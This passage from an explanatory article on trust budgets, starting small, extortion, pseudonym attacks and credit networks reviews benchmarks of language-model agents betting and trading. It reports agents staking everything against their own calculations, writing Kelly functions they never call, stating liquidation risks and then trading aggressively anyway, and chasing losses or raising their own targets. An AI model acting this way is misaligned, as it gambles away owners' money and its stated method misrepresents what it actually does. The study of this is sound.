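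A trust budget without an allowance does worse. The guaranteed value of this game is 1, and Alice can secure it only by choosing between her two actions with equal probability. Her expected payoff is then exactly 1 whatever Bob does, so she never gains a surplus and has to keep choosing at random. Eventually she plays the wrong action, and she ends up with 1 per round against both versions of Bob. An allowance of 1 would let her commit to an action in the first round and average 3/2.

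Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting, so they also consider more forgiving partners. They call Bob flexible if Alice can judge a strategy by following it for some fixed number of rounds, whatever she did before. Several existing learning algorithms have guarantees against flexible partners. However, a Bob who is also learning often isn't flexible. If he uses fictitious play, the time Alice needs to change his behavior grows with the number of rounds they have already played. After 100 rounds of a1, for example, she would have to play a2 for more than 100 rounds before he switched to b2, and she would earn nothing in the meantime.

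A weaker condition does cover this kind of learner. Bob is open-ended if Alice's past mistakes have no lasting effect: whenever she commits to one of her candidate strategies for good, her average payoff approaches the same value, however long that takes. Loftin and Oliehoek's Theorem 4.7 concerns these partners. In their coordination game, each player has N actions, with N at least 3, and Alice earns 1 if her action matches Bob's and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended Bob against whom Alice's long-run average falls short of what the best fixed action would have earned by at least

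½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as we like. The shortfall is about 0.06 per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows.

In the proof, Bob knows Alice's algorithm and starts by playing at random. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, Bob can work out by which round it will almost certainly have done so. After that round, he matches Alice only when she has just played the action she was least likely to settle on. If the algorithm never stops experimenting, Bob predicts how long Alice will stay with each action she tries. He plays at random until she has probably moved on, and would match her only if she stayed longer. She could have earned 1 per round by sticking with any action, but she always leaves too early and averages about 1/N. For algorithms that may do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments.

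The theorem is about missed opportunities and doesn't affect loss limits. In the coordination game, Alice can guarantee herself 1/N per round by playing at random, and she gets roughly that much with this obstructive Bob. A trust budget can still limit her losses here, but no algorithm can guarantee that a partner willing to cooperate will end up doing so.

The result also depends on a partner built to defeat one particular algorithm. For algorithms that may or may not settle down, Bob's strategy may be impossible for a computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a practical algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer could run. They suggest considering only partners who have a reason to adapt. If Bob is sure Alice will play a1, for instance, he gains nothing from a grim trigger, since always playing b1 is simpler and earns the same.

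### Partners who forget

Two papers from 2026 avoid the impossibility by limiting how long the past can influence the partner. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* studies games played in episodes and assumes that the partner responds only to the agent's last m policies, always in the same way. An early mistake can therefore influence the partner for only m episodes, and once the agent has followed one policy for m episodes, it sees the partner's settled response to that policy. The agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned, given the responses that policy would have brought about.

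Liu and colleagues, who use a similar regret measure, identify which limits of this kind are necessary. The strategy they compare the agent with must not change too quickly, and both that strategy and the partner must have imperfect memories. Restricting the partner's memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because players can use their own moves to carry information forward. For example, a partner that cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the previous round needs to remember just one round, but after a single defection it will never cooperate again, since its own defection in each round leads it to defect in the next.

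Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially. With a decay factor of 1/2, if the last five rounds are the same, anything that happened earlier can change the probability of an action by at most about 1.6%. This rules out grim triggers, for which one old defection changes the probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. Under these conditions, the agent's regret per round approaches zero in a long match, provided that it can solve a difficult optimisation problem. They also give an algorithm that doesn't need to solve this problem, but it requires the partner to change its strategy slowly.

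These assumptions are plausible for many partners, but an agent dealing with a stranger has to make its first move before it can test them.

### Starting small

The agent can avoid the problem if it can reduce the size of the deal, as a buyer does by placing a small first order. With an allowance of 0.01, it can cooperate with certainty at 4% of the usual stakes, so even a grim-trigger partner never sees it defect. If the partner cooperates too, the agent gains 0.02 and its budget triples to 0.03. After two more rounds, the budget reaches 0.27, which is enough for full stakes from round 4. Compared with full cooperation from the start, the agent loses 1.24 over the whole relationship, rather than the 50 it lost by defecting in the first round.

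In a similar strategy, which biologists call "raising the stakes", a player invests little at first and then more if its partner matches the investment. *The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. The subjects gave more as the rounds went on, both to a stooge who always matched them and to partners who were free to choose. They also tended to match changes in what their partner gave.

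A first step can also be too small to be useful, however. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed total at stake. In one condition a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, and in another the players proposed the division. In both, joint payoffs were highest with somewhat more than a third of the total in the first round. If the first round is worth almost nothing, even someone who plans to defect later gives up little by cooperating in it, so the other player learns little from that cooperation. Players who proposed the division moved towards the best one, and they earned more with it than players who were given the same division by the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that proposing a small start may be a sign of good intentions.

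Starting small also makes it harder for cheats to move from one victim to the next. In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, Ghosh and Ray (1996) study communities where strangers meet at random, know nothing of each other's past and can leave whenever they like. Some people in these communities care only about the present. New partners therefore test each other first and cooperate fully only if the test succeeds, so anyone who cheats and leaves has to start again with someone else. Ray notes that the short-sighted people make cooperation possible, because their presence makes it harder to establish a new relationship. If everyone were known to be patient, new partners could agree to skip the slow start, and cheats would lose little by leaving. In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) show that uncertainty about a partner's patience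 gives each side its own reason to proceed gradually.

Good partners can establish cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first (Watson, 2002, *Starting Small and Commitment*). Watson's earlier paper, *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), analyses partners who jointly choose the stakes of their relationship without knowing each other's intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models the same problem for buyers seeking suppliers abroad, who place a trial order to find out whether a firm in a developing country can handle a large project.

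### How fast the stakes can rise

In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) work out how quickly trust should grow when one side controls the stakes. In each round, the agent chooses a trust level α between 0 and 1. If the partner cooperates, each side earns α and the relationship continues. If the partner betrays the agent, the partner gains αx, the agent loses αc, and the relationship ends. Only the partner knows x, which measures how tempting betrayal is in rounds of full cooperation.

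With a discount factor of γ, endless cooperation at full trust is worth 1/(1 − γ) to the partner. A partner is good if x is at most this value, and bad otherwise. If γ is 0.905, the threshold is about 10.5 rounds.

A bad partner will betray the agent eventually, and the agent wants this to happen while the stakes are small. But if the stakes are about to rise sharply, a bad partner will wait. Suppose the trust level is α now and α′ in the next round. The partner can take αx now, or cooperate once more and then betray, which is worth α + γα′x. The two options are equally good when

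α′/α = (x − 1) / (γx).

A partner with temptation x prefers to betray now if trust grows more slowly than a critical rate, which is 6.8% per round for x = 30 and 0.9% for x = 11.5. The agent can therefore raise the stakes fairly quickly at first, while the most tempted partners reveal themselves, but then has to slow down to expose the less tempted ones. After the last bad partner has left, the agent trusts fully, and good partners cooperate forever.

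The agent must also have no reason to abandon the plan. Suppose all bad partners were expected to betray in the first round, when the stakes are tiny. Anyone who cooperated would then appear to be good, so the agent would want to jump straight to full trust. A bad partner who foresaw this would cooperate in the first round and betray in the second. Hua and Watson rule out such plans by requiring that the agent never gain from jumping ahead or from postponing an increase. As the rounds become very short, only one plan meets this requirement.

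On that path, with q for the share of good partners and r for the discount rate, the opening trust level is

q<sup>1 + rc</sup>.

Hua and Watson give this formula for c = 1 and evenly spread temptations, but their equations imply it for any spread. The product rc is the loss from a betrayal at full trust relative to the value of permanent cooperation. When rc is small, the agent should start with a trust level close to q.

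The table uses r = 0.1 and c = 1, so permanent full cooperation is worth 10 to the agent. It compares the agent's expected gains from starting small and from trusting fully at once, when every bad partner would betray immediately.

| Share of good partners | Opening trust level | Gain from starting small | Gain from full trust at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 33% | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
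| 20% | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

If half of all partners are good, starting small hardly matters. If only 5% are, an agent that must choose between full trust and none should refuse to deal, but an agent that can start small still expects a gain.

Building trust this cautiously takes time. If bad partners have temptations spread evenly between about 10 and 30, and a third of all partners are good, trust reaches 90% of its maximum after about 33 units of time. If a fifth are good, it takes about 64. A relationship that is likely to end sooner needs a different calculation.

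### How large the first step should be

Many bad partners cheat at the first opportunity. Suppose a share q of partners cooperate at any stakes and the rest always defect. The agent first plays the Prisoner's Dilemma at a fraction s of the full stakes. It triples the stakes after each success, up to the full amount, and stops after a betrayal.

Tripling the opening stakes has two effects:

- With a cooperative partner, the agent skips the smallest round and gains an extra round at full stakes, which is worth 1/2 − s/2.
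- With a defector, it loses 3s/4 instead of s/4, which is s/2 more.

The larger opening pays if

q × (1/2 − s/2) > (1 − q) × s/2,

which simplifies to q > s. The agent should therefore keep tripling its planned opening as long as it is below the share of cooperative partners. The best opening then lies between q and 3q, or at full stakes if that comes first.

This assumes that the relationship lasts long enough to reach full stakes. In a shorter one, the agent may not recover what it risks on bad partners. An agent that starts at full stakes breaks even after (1 − q)/(2q) rounds. One that starts with a very small stake and triples it every round comes out ahead once q × 3<sup>n</sup> exceeds 1, where n is the number of rounds.

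| Share of cooperative partners | Rounds needed at full stakes | Rounds needed with a very small opening |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 5% | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 |

For a relationship much longer than this, the exact length makes little difference to the first step. If one supplier in ten is honest and a full order costs $20, the first order should be between $2 and $6. If dishonest suppliers may wait for larger orders, Hua and Watson's formula gives a first order of about $1.60, and each later order has to grow by much less than threefold. Payoffs and minimum orders in a real market will change these figures. The agent may also need an allowance that covers several such orders in case it has bad luck.

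## What can a patient exploiter still take?

Starting small protects an agent from partners who cheat early. A more patient partner can deal honestly until the agent has built up a large surplus, then cheat. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this attack on reputation systems "oscillation" and notes that the attacker may repeat it. The trust rule doesn't prevent the attack because it limits the agent's losses but not the partner's gains.

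### Building up a surplus and taking it back

Suppose both sides cooperate for 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ignoring any initial allowance, the agent then has a surplus of 25, enough to cover 100 betrayals. If the partner betrays the agent in each of the next 100 rounds, the agent earns 37.5 over the 150 rounds, the same as it could have secured by defecting throughout. The partner earns 137.5, compared with 112.5 if it had cooperated in every round.

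The partner earns as much as the agent during the build-up, whereas a poker player can only win back chips they gave away earlier. Each betrayal then earns the partner 0.75 more than mutual defection would, three times what the agent loses.

The partner can do just as well without waiting. If it repeats a cycle of one cooperation and two defections, it averages the same 0.917 per round and leaves the agent the same 0.25, although the agent's surplus never rises above 0.50.

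The owner can cap the budget, as Roman and colleagues' ARCTIC algorithm does, or withdraw part of every gain so that the agent can't stake it again. The two measures work against different kinds of cheating:

| Rule | Loss if the partner turns after 50 good rounds | Agent's average if the partner cheats as often as the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole surplus at risk | 25 | 0.25 |
| Budget capped at 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
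| Half of every gain withdrawn | 12.5 | 0.375 |
| Cap and withdrawal | 1 | 0.375 |

A cap does nothing against steady cheating, because the partner can take back each gain before the budget outgrows the cap. Withdrawing half of each gain leaves enough for only one betrayal per cooperative move, and the owner keeps the rest. Locking in half of the highest surplus so far, as in portfolio protection, is weaker, because the partner can hold the surplus below its old peak and prevent the owner from locking in any more.

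Withdrawals also make the agent less tolerant of honest partners who have bad luck. With three stakes to start and a partner who reciprocates 60% of the time, the chance that the budget runs out rises from 10% to 30% if the owner withdraws half of every gain.

Smaller stakes also give an agent time to notice that its partner has changed. If the agent has a surplus of $600 from one supplier and places a $600 order, the supplier can take everything at once. With $20 orders, the supplier has to fail 30 times in a row to take that much, and the agent can stop after the third failure with $540 left. The rule would let the agent continue, so it could still lose the full $600 if it doesn't notice the change. A supplier who spreads its failures out is much harder to catch.

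*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that decides which AI agent to believe when several make conflicting claims. Two of its safeguards would also suit a trading agent. A good record in one field doesn't count in another, and every record moves halfway back to neutral in 30 days. Under similar rules, a supplier couldn't use years of cheap snack deliveries to win one large order for electronics.

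### Keeping the agent just above its floor

A partner can also exploit the agent without reducing the agent's surplus over the long run. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs. With the extortionate strategies, the partner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the agent's, where the partner chooses any χ above 1. The partner only needs to remember the last round.

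With the payoffs used here and χ = 3, their equations give this strategy, among others:

| Last round | Chance that the partner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the agent always cooperates, the partner cooperates in 60% of rounds. The agent averages 0.45 and the partner 0.85, so their gains over 0.25 are 0.20 and 0.60. Most of the literature uses payoffs of 5 for betraying a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed. With those payoffs and the same χ, Press and Dyson calculate best scores of 3.73 for the exploiter and 1.91 for the other player.

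The ratio holds however the agent plays. To see why, compare the chances in the table with what the partner did in the last round. After mutual cooperation, its chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 0.8, a change of −0.2. In the other three cases the changes are −0.5, +0.3 and 0. Over a long match these changes must average out to zero, or the partner's rate of cooperation would drift beyond 0 or 1. In all four cases, the change equals

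0.2 × (partner's gain − 3 × agent's gain),

so the expression in brackets also averages zero.

Under the trust rule, the agent has no reason to object, since its surplus still grows by 0.20 per round on average. If the agent defects in protest, both sides drop to 0.25, so the agent loses 0.20 per round and the partner loses 0.60. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the partner may respond with a better offer. If the partner has fixed its strategy, refusing only lowers the agent's payoff. Keeping a longer record doesn't help either, since Press and Dyson prove that a player with a longer memory has no advantage here.

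A greedier partner with χ = 10 would leave a cooperative agent 0.315 and take 0.895. As χ grows, the partner's best average approaches 0.917, the same average it would get by cooperating once and defecting twice.

Extortion also works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. In long matches where the players knew they were facing a computer, extortionate strategies earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

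### Demanding a fair share

One response to a patient exploiter is to raise the floor, for example from 0.25 to 0.60. This requires a second account, separate from the trust budget, that tracks how far the agent's payoffs are above or below 0.60. The agent should cooperate only while both are positive. The higher floor can't replace the guaranteed value in the trust budget, because no strategy can secure 0.60 against a partner who defects.

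Suppose the fairness account starts at 3. The extortioner with χ = 3 reduces it by 0.15 per round, so the agent stops cooperating after 20 rounds. A partner who knows the rule would do better to cooperate 80% of the time, which gives the agent exactly 0.60 and the partner 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 the partner would get from full cooperation. The account should pause while both sides are defecting. Otherwise it would fall by another 0.35 per round, and a partner who wanted to make amends would have a growing deficit to make up.

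The research on standing up to extortion is mixed. *Outlearning extortioners* finds that "unbending" strategies, which don't give in, can lead to fairness and cooperation. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners resist this pressure when they earn a bonus for being more competitive. An agent usually can't tell whether its partner receives such a bonus.

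A fairness account also requires the agent to know what a fair share is. A supplier who leaves the agent little profit may be greedy or may have high costs, which the agent rarely sees. Two agents can also ask for too much between them. Full cooperation brings in 1.50 per round in total, so if each insists on 0.80, at least one will eventually stop cooperating.

Competing offers are a better benchmark. If another supplier reliably offers terms worth 0.60 per round, the agent can secure 0.60 without this partner, and the ordinary trust budget should use that figure as its guaranteed value. Without such an alternative, a fairness account is a bargaining tactic that may lose the agent a profitable relationship. The tactic is worth trying when the relationship will be long and the partner seems able to adapt.

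### Returning under a new name

The trust rule limits how much the agent can lose to each partner, so a partner who can change names can exploit the initial allowance again under each new one. With an allowance of 0.25, the agent cooperates once with each new name. A partner who uses a hundred names can therefore make the agent lose 25, and gains 0.75 more from each betrayal than from mutual defection.

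In open markets for AI agents, new names and good reviews are cheap. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a standard for recording the identities and reviews of AI agents on blockchains. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of false identities. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. An agent that gives well-reviewed strangers a larger allowance would therefore make faking a reputation more profitable.

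The agent could instead give strangers no allowance, so that each newcomer has to cooperate first while the agent defects. The agent can then risk three full cooperative moves. A cheat who betrays all three and then changes names averages 0.75 per round, no more than an honest partner would earn. The agent never falls below its guaranteed value.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this kind of treatment "paying your dues" and ask whether a community can avoid it. In their model, players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, can see each other's records and can change names for free. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. In each round a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Friedman and Resnick prove that if the population is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium gives players an average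 of much more than

1 − α/(2 − α).

If 10% of players leave each round, that is about 0.95, compared with 1 when nobody can change names. A player with a good record must have more to lose than a newcomer. The least wasteful way to arrange this is to let established players defect against newcomers, because the established players receive part of what the newcomers lose. Making newcomers start with small deals wastes more, since nobody receives what they give up.

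Two newcomers in this model cooperate, which avoids the deadlock between two agents that both start without an allowance. This works because everyone can check whether a player has followed the rules, which an agent that knows only its own dealings can't do.

Entry fees are another way to discourage new names. In the example, the fee has to be at least 0.75, the cheat's gain, to make a single betrayal unprofitable, although the agent loses only 0.25. Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who have less money or plan only a short stay.

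They prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying but signs the new identifier without seeing it, so even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a less private scheme for AI agents, which would tie each agent to a human principal so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

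### Credit lines instead of names

An agent can also limit its losses without knowing who is behind a name. In a credit network, each member decides how much credit to extend to each of the others, and strangers can trade only through a chain of members who trust one another. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) explains why false identities don't help an attacker. The attacker's identities can extend each other unlimited credit, but to buy anything from an honest member they need credit from someone honest. If one honest member grants the attacker 20 units, the attacker can spend 20 and disappear, whether it has one name or 10,000, and the member who granted the credit bears the loss.

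*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this to payments by AI agents. Its system approves a payment only if a path from the buyer to the seller has enough unused trust. In tests, the amount at risk stayed the same with up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reviews, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities.

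Limiting trust this way often prevents honest strangers from trading. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from Ethereum transactions, even the loosest settings allowed only half of 100 sampled payments. *Sybilproof transitive trust protocols* (Resnick and Sami, 2009) shows that some friction is unavoidable when people trust each other through intermediaries. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the payment network only to help buyers choose whom to deal with, rating sellers by their payment links to parties the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost the buyers 20% of their total spending.

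But credit limits don't stop a patient attacker from earning more credit. When a buyer is satisfied, AgentValve raises the buyer's trust in the seller by the full price of the order. Suppose an agent makes a $2 profit on each of ten $20 orders. AgentValve would then let it risk another $200 with that seller, while a trust budget would grow by only $20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit caps the possible losses at any one moment, and that losses over time can exceed it. An agent in an open market could use both methods, because a trust budget caps the total loss to each name and a credit network caps the current loss across all names.

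### Many partners at once

An agent that deals with several partners at once has to decide whether they share a budget. Suppose it has ten suppliers, a normal order costs $20 and the owner can afford to lose $60. A single pool of $60 won't cap the loss at $60 if the agent checks each order against the pool but deducts nothing until a delivery fails. The agent could then place a $60 order with each supplier and lose $600 if none of them deliver.

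The agent has to reserve the money when it places the order. AgentValve does this by checking the available trust and reserving it in a single step, so that two payments can't use the same amount.

| Arrangement | Most that ten suppliers can take | $20 orders open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets of $60 | $600 | 30 |
| Separate budgets of $6 | $60 | 0 |
| Pool of $60 without reservations | $600 | 30 |
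| Pool of $60 with reservations | $60 | 3 |

Of these arrangements, only a pool with reservations stays within the owner's limit and still allows full-sized orders. But a slow supplier can block the pool without stealing anything, because its share stays reserved until the order arrives or the agent gives up on it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a malicious buyer deliberately keeps trust reserved until a deadline passes. Limiting how much of the pool any one supplier can tie up would help.

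Even one dishonest partner can drain a pool, as the ruin calculations showed. Partners who plan their betrayals together can do more damage, because they can wait to default until the agent has as many open orders as its pool allows. The reserved total is therefore the right measure of risk, however reliable each partner has been on its own. The same problem arises when one partner owes money to many agents. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2019) adds a cap on what everyone together can lose if that partner defaults.

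### Using one partner's gains to trust another

With a shared budget, the agent can use gains from one partner to try out others. If it has earned a $200 surplus with supplier A, it can place a $20 trial order with each of ten new suppliers. Even if all ten fail, the guarantee still holds for the agent's total. The source of the gains doesn't matter, as long as the agent reserves every stake and the owner cares only about the overall result.

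The pool lets the agent look for better suppliers without a new allowance for each one, and an attacker with a thousand names can't take more than the pool holds. But the pool also creates two bad incentives.

If the newcomers empty the pool, the agent has nothing left to risk on supplier A, even though A has always delivered. Suppliers that expect this have less to gain from protecting the relationship and more reason to cheat while the agent still has money to lose.

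A cheat can also use several names. Under its main name it always cooperates, adding 0.50 to the agent's surplus each time. Under each of the others, which are disposable, it betrays the agent once and takes 0.25 from the surplus. With two betrayals for every cooperative move, the surplus stops growing, as it does with the partner who cooperates once and defects twice. But the main name has a perfect record, so the agent will never suspect it. If the agent kept a separate budget for each name and gave newcomers no allowance, the cheat would have to provide some gains under a disposable name before taking anything under it.

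The owner can let gains from one partner pay for trials with others without merging the accounts. For example, the owner could move $60 of the $200 earned with A to a fund for trial orders and leave $140 as A's own budget. If every newcomer cheats, the agent loses the $60 and keeps trading with A. If a newcomer proves reliable, the fund pays for its first order, and after that the newcomer has to earn its own budget.

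## Do AI agents size their risks well when left to themselves?

Every rule so far assumes that the agent calculates its stake correctly and keeps to it. Many AI agents are language models, which can explain the Kelly fraction but may not apply it when they bet. Researchers have tested how these models handle football bets, trades and slot machines, and how readily they trust one another.

### Knowing the formula but not using it

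*KellyBench* gave five language models a bankroll to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the model saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, and could write and run its own prediction programs. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. Its goal was to grow the bankroll as much as possible over the season. Each model played the season five times.

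| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning. But in nine runs the model used neither Kelly nor any other principled method to size its bets, and in seven it wrote a Kelly function that it never called. GPT-5.4 discussed the formula at length and then staked flat percentages. One Gemini run applied its Kelly fraction to an imaginary bankroll of £200 instead of its real one, so its stakes didn't grow with its gains.

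In one run, Kimi had a correct function for sizing bets at a cautious quarter of the Kelly amount, but never ran it. It got stuck sending about 50 garbled commands in a row, and then a malformed call accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In another run, Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation and deliberately staked everything on its last bet. A limit enforced from outside the model could have blocked both bets.

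The losses came mainly from poor predictions, though, rather than poor sizing. The models' predictions were worse than those implied by the odds, which also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%. The Kelly formula can't correct a bad estimate. On the opening day, a program written by Claude Opus gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, at odds that would earn a profit of seven times the stake. The Kelly fraction for those numbers is 32%. The program bet a quarter of that, £17 out of £220, and Burnley lost. The odds implied a chance of only 12.5%, at which the right stake is zero.

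Small stakes limited the damage from such mistakes. Claude Opus mostly staked 15% to 25% of the Kelly amount and never went bankrupt. Its most profitable run relied on a program that had seemed to earn 9,858% on past data because of a programming error. *KellyBench* attributes the run's real profit to its cautious stakes, which never exceeded 8% of the bankroll. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that it couldn't beat the odds and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays, about the smallest stake the rules allowed.

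The ranking is uncertain because it rests on one season and five runs per model, and the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus isn't statistically significant. There is no known rerun with newer models.

### Newer models and live markets

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) tested more recent models on a different staking task. The agents built programs to predict returns on futures contracts, with the names and dates hidden. They then staked a virtual balance of $10 on those predictions over four rounds. In each round, an agent gained or lost its stake multiplied by a score between −1 and 1.

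Of 16 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that could choose their stakes, 11 staked their whole balance in every round. This was less risky than it sounds, because typical scores were only about 0.04, so a full stake usually changed the balance by about 4%. If a full stake could only gain or lose 4%, a Kelly bettor would also stake everything whenever the chance of a gain exceeded 52%. Letting the agents choose their stakes made almost no difference to their returns.

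The agents made a more costly mistake in choosing what to stake on. The platform let them practise on one year of data in which the long-term patterns happened to be reversed. Eight agents then inverted their predictions, and 24 of their 25 stakes on inverted predictions lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. These agents gave a short, recent record more weight than a long one. An agent that judges strangers the same way could trust one too much after a few good deliveries.

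Half of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything. Caution may not explain this, since some of these agents ended their turn while still building their programs and nothing restarted them. The researchers run the platform and built the benchmark program that none of the agents beat.

Trading at live prices gives a less favourable picture of how agents size their risks. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, examined 6,400 completed trades by agents that people had set up to trade cryptocurrency contracts and similar products. Most of the money was virtual, and the agents could use leverage. With a leverage of 5, a trader controls a position worth five times the money put up, so a price move of about 20% against the trader uses up that money and the exchange closes the position.

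A careful trader uses less leverage when prices are more volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted the trades into six groups by volatility and found a median leverage of 5 in every group, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. To keep the risk the same in both, the agents would have needed leverage below 1 in the most volatile group. Forced closures rose from 0.7% of trades in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

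The owners share responsibility for this, because each chose a risk setting that strongly influenced the leverage. Reminding the agents of the danger didn't help. Some prompts required an agent to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed its position. Agents did so in 45% of their trades but chose the same sizes anyway. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of those trades, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think agents mostly stated the figure when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the calculation probably didn't cause the extra losses.

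### Betting more after wins and after losses

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid out three times the stake, the same odds as trusting a partner who reciprocates 30% of the time and returns a profit of twice the stake. Each bet loses 10% on average, so the Kelly fraction is zero and the best decision is to stop at once. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose bets between $5 and $100.

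| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with variable bets | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

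Part of this gap follows from the rules. At $10 a bet, a model needs at least ten bets to lose $100, and most models stopped sooner. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with three of the models, which had to bet a set amount every time in some games and could bet anything up to that amount in others. They went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points, at every limit. At a limit of $70, Gemini went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the full amount. When it could choose, it bet less, about $48 on average, but played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

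A further test with Llama isolated the cause, which was the freedom to change the bet every round. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed bet of $70, 5% when it chose its bet once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. With a fixed bet, Llama usually stopped at its first loss, so the freedom to change the bet affected how long it played as well as how much it staked. A cap on each bet therefore gives little protection if the agent can keep betting, whereas a trust budget also limits the total risked.

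The models raised their bets after wins as well as after losses. Lee and colleagues measured each bet as a share of the current balance. When the models could choose, this share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. For example, a model that bet $20 out of $100 and won would have $140 and might bet about $36 next. If it lost, it would have $80 and might bet about $25. A Kelly bettor with unchanged odds would keep the share the same and bet $28 or $16. (The averages count any fall in the share as zero, so they overstate the typical change.)

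A trust budget also allows larger stakes after gains, but it counts only expected gains. An agent that knows this machine's odds would deduct $2 from its surplus for every $20 bet, whether it won or lost. If an owner tells a model to "risk only your winnings", the model may instead follow the unsafe rule Risk What You've Won, which counts a lucky $40 win as surplus.

Lee and colleagues also report that some models reasoned as if their profits were house money, but they support this with only a few selected quotations. By contrast, they systematically counted language about recovering losses, and found more of it with variable bets in five of the six models.

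In a related game with a choice of losing investments, asking the models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. By a strict count, the models raised their goal during play in 25% to 37% of these games. An owner who wants an agent to play safer as it nears a target should therefore set the target and not let the agent change it.

These six models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small versions, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The staking test by Bencsik and colleagues used much newer models, but its bets were favourable for most agents, so it doesn't show whether those models would quit a game with unfavourable odds.

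### What an agent pays to check its teammates

Trusting a teammate differs from betting on football results, market prices or slot machines because a teammate can choose to betray the agent. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how models treat teammates in a game where checking someone's work costs money.

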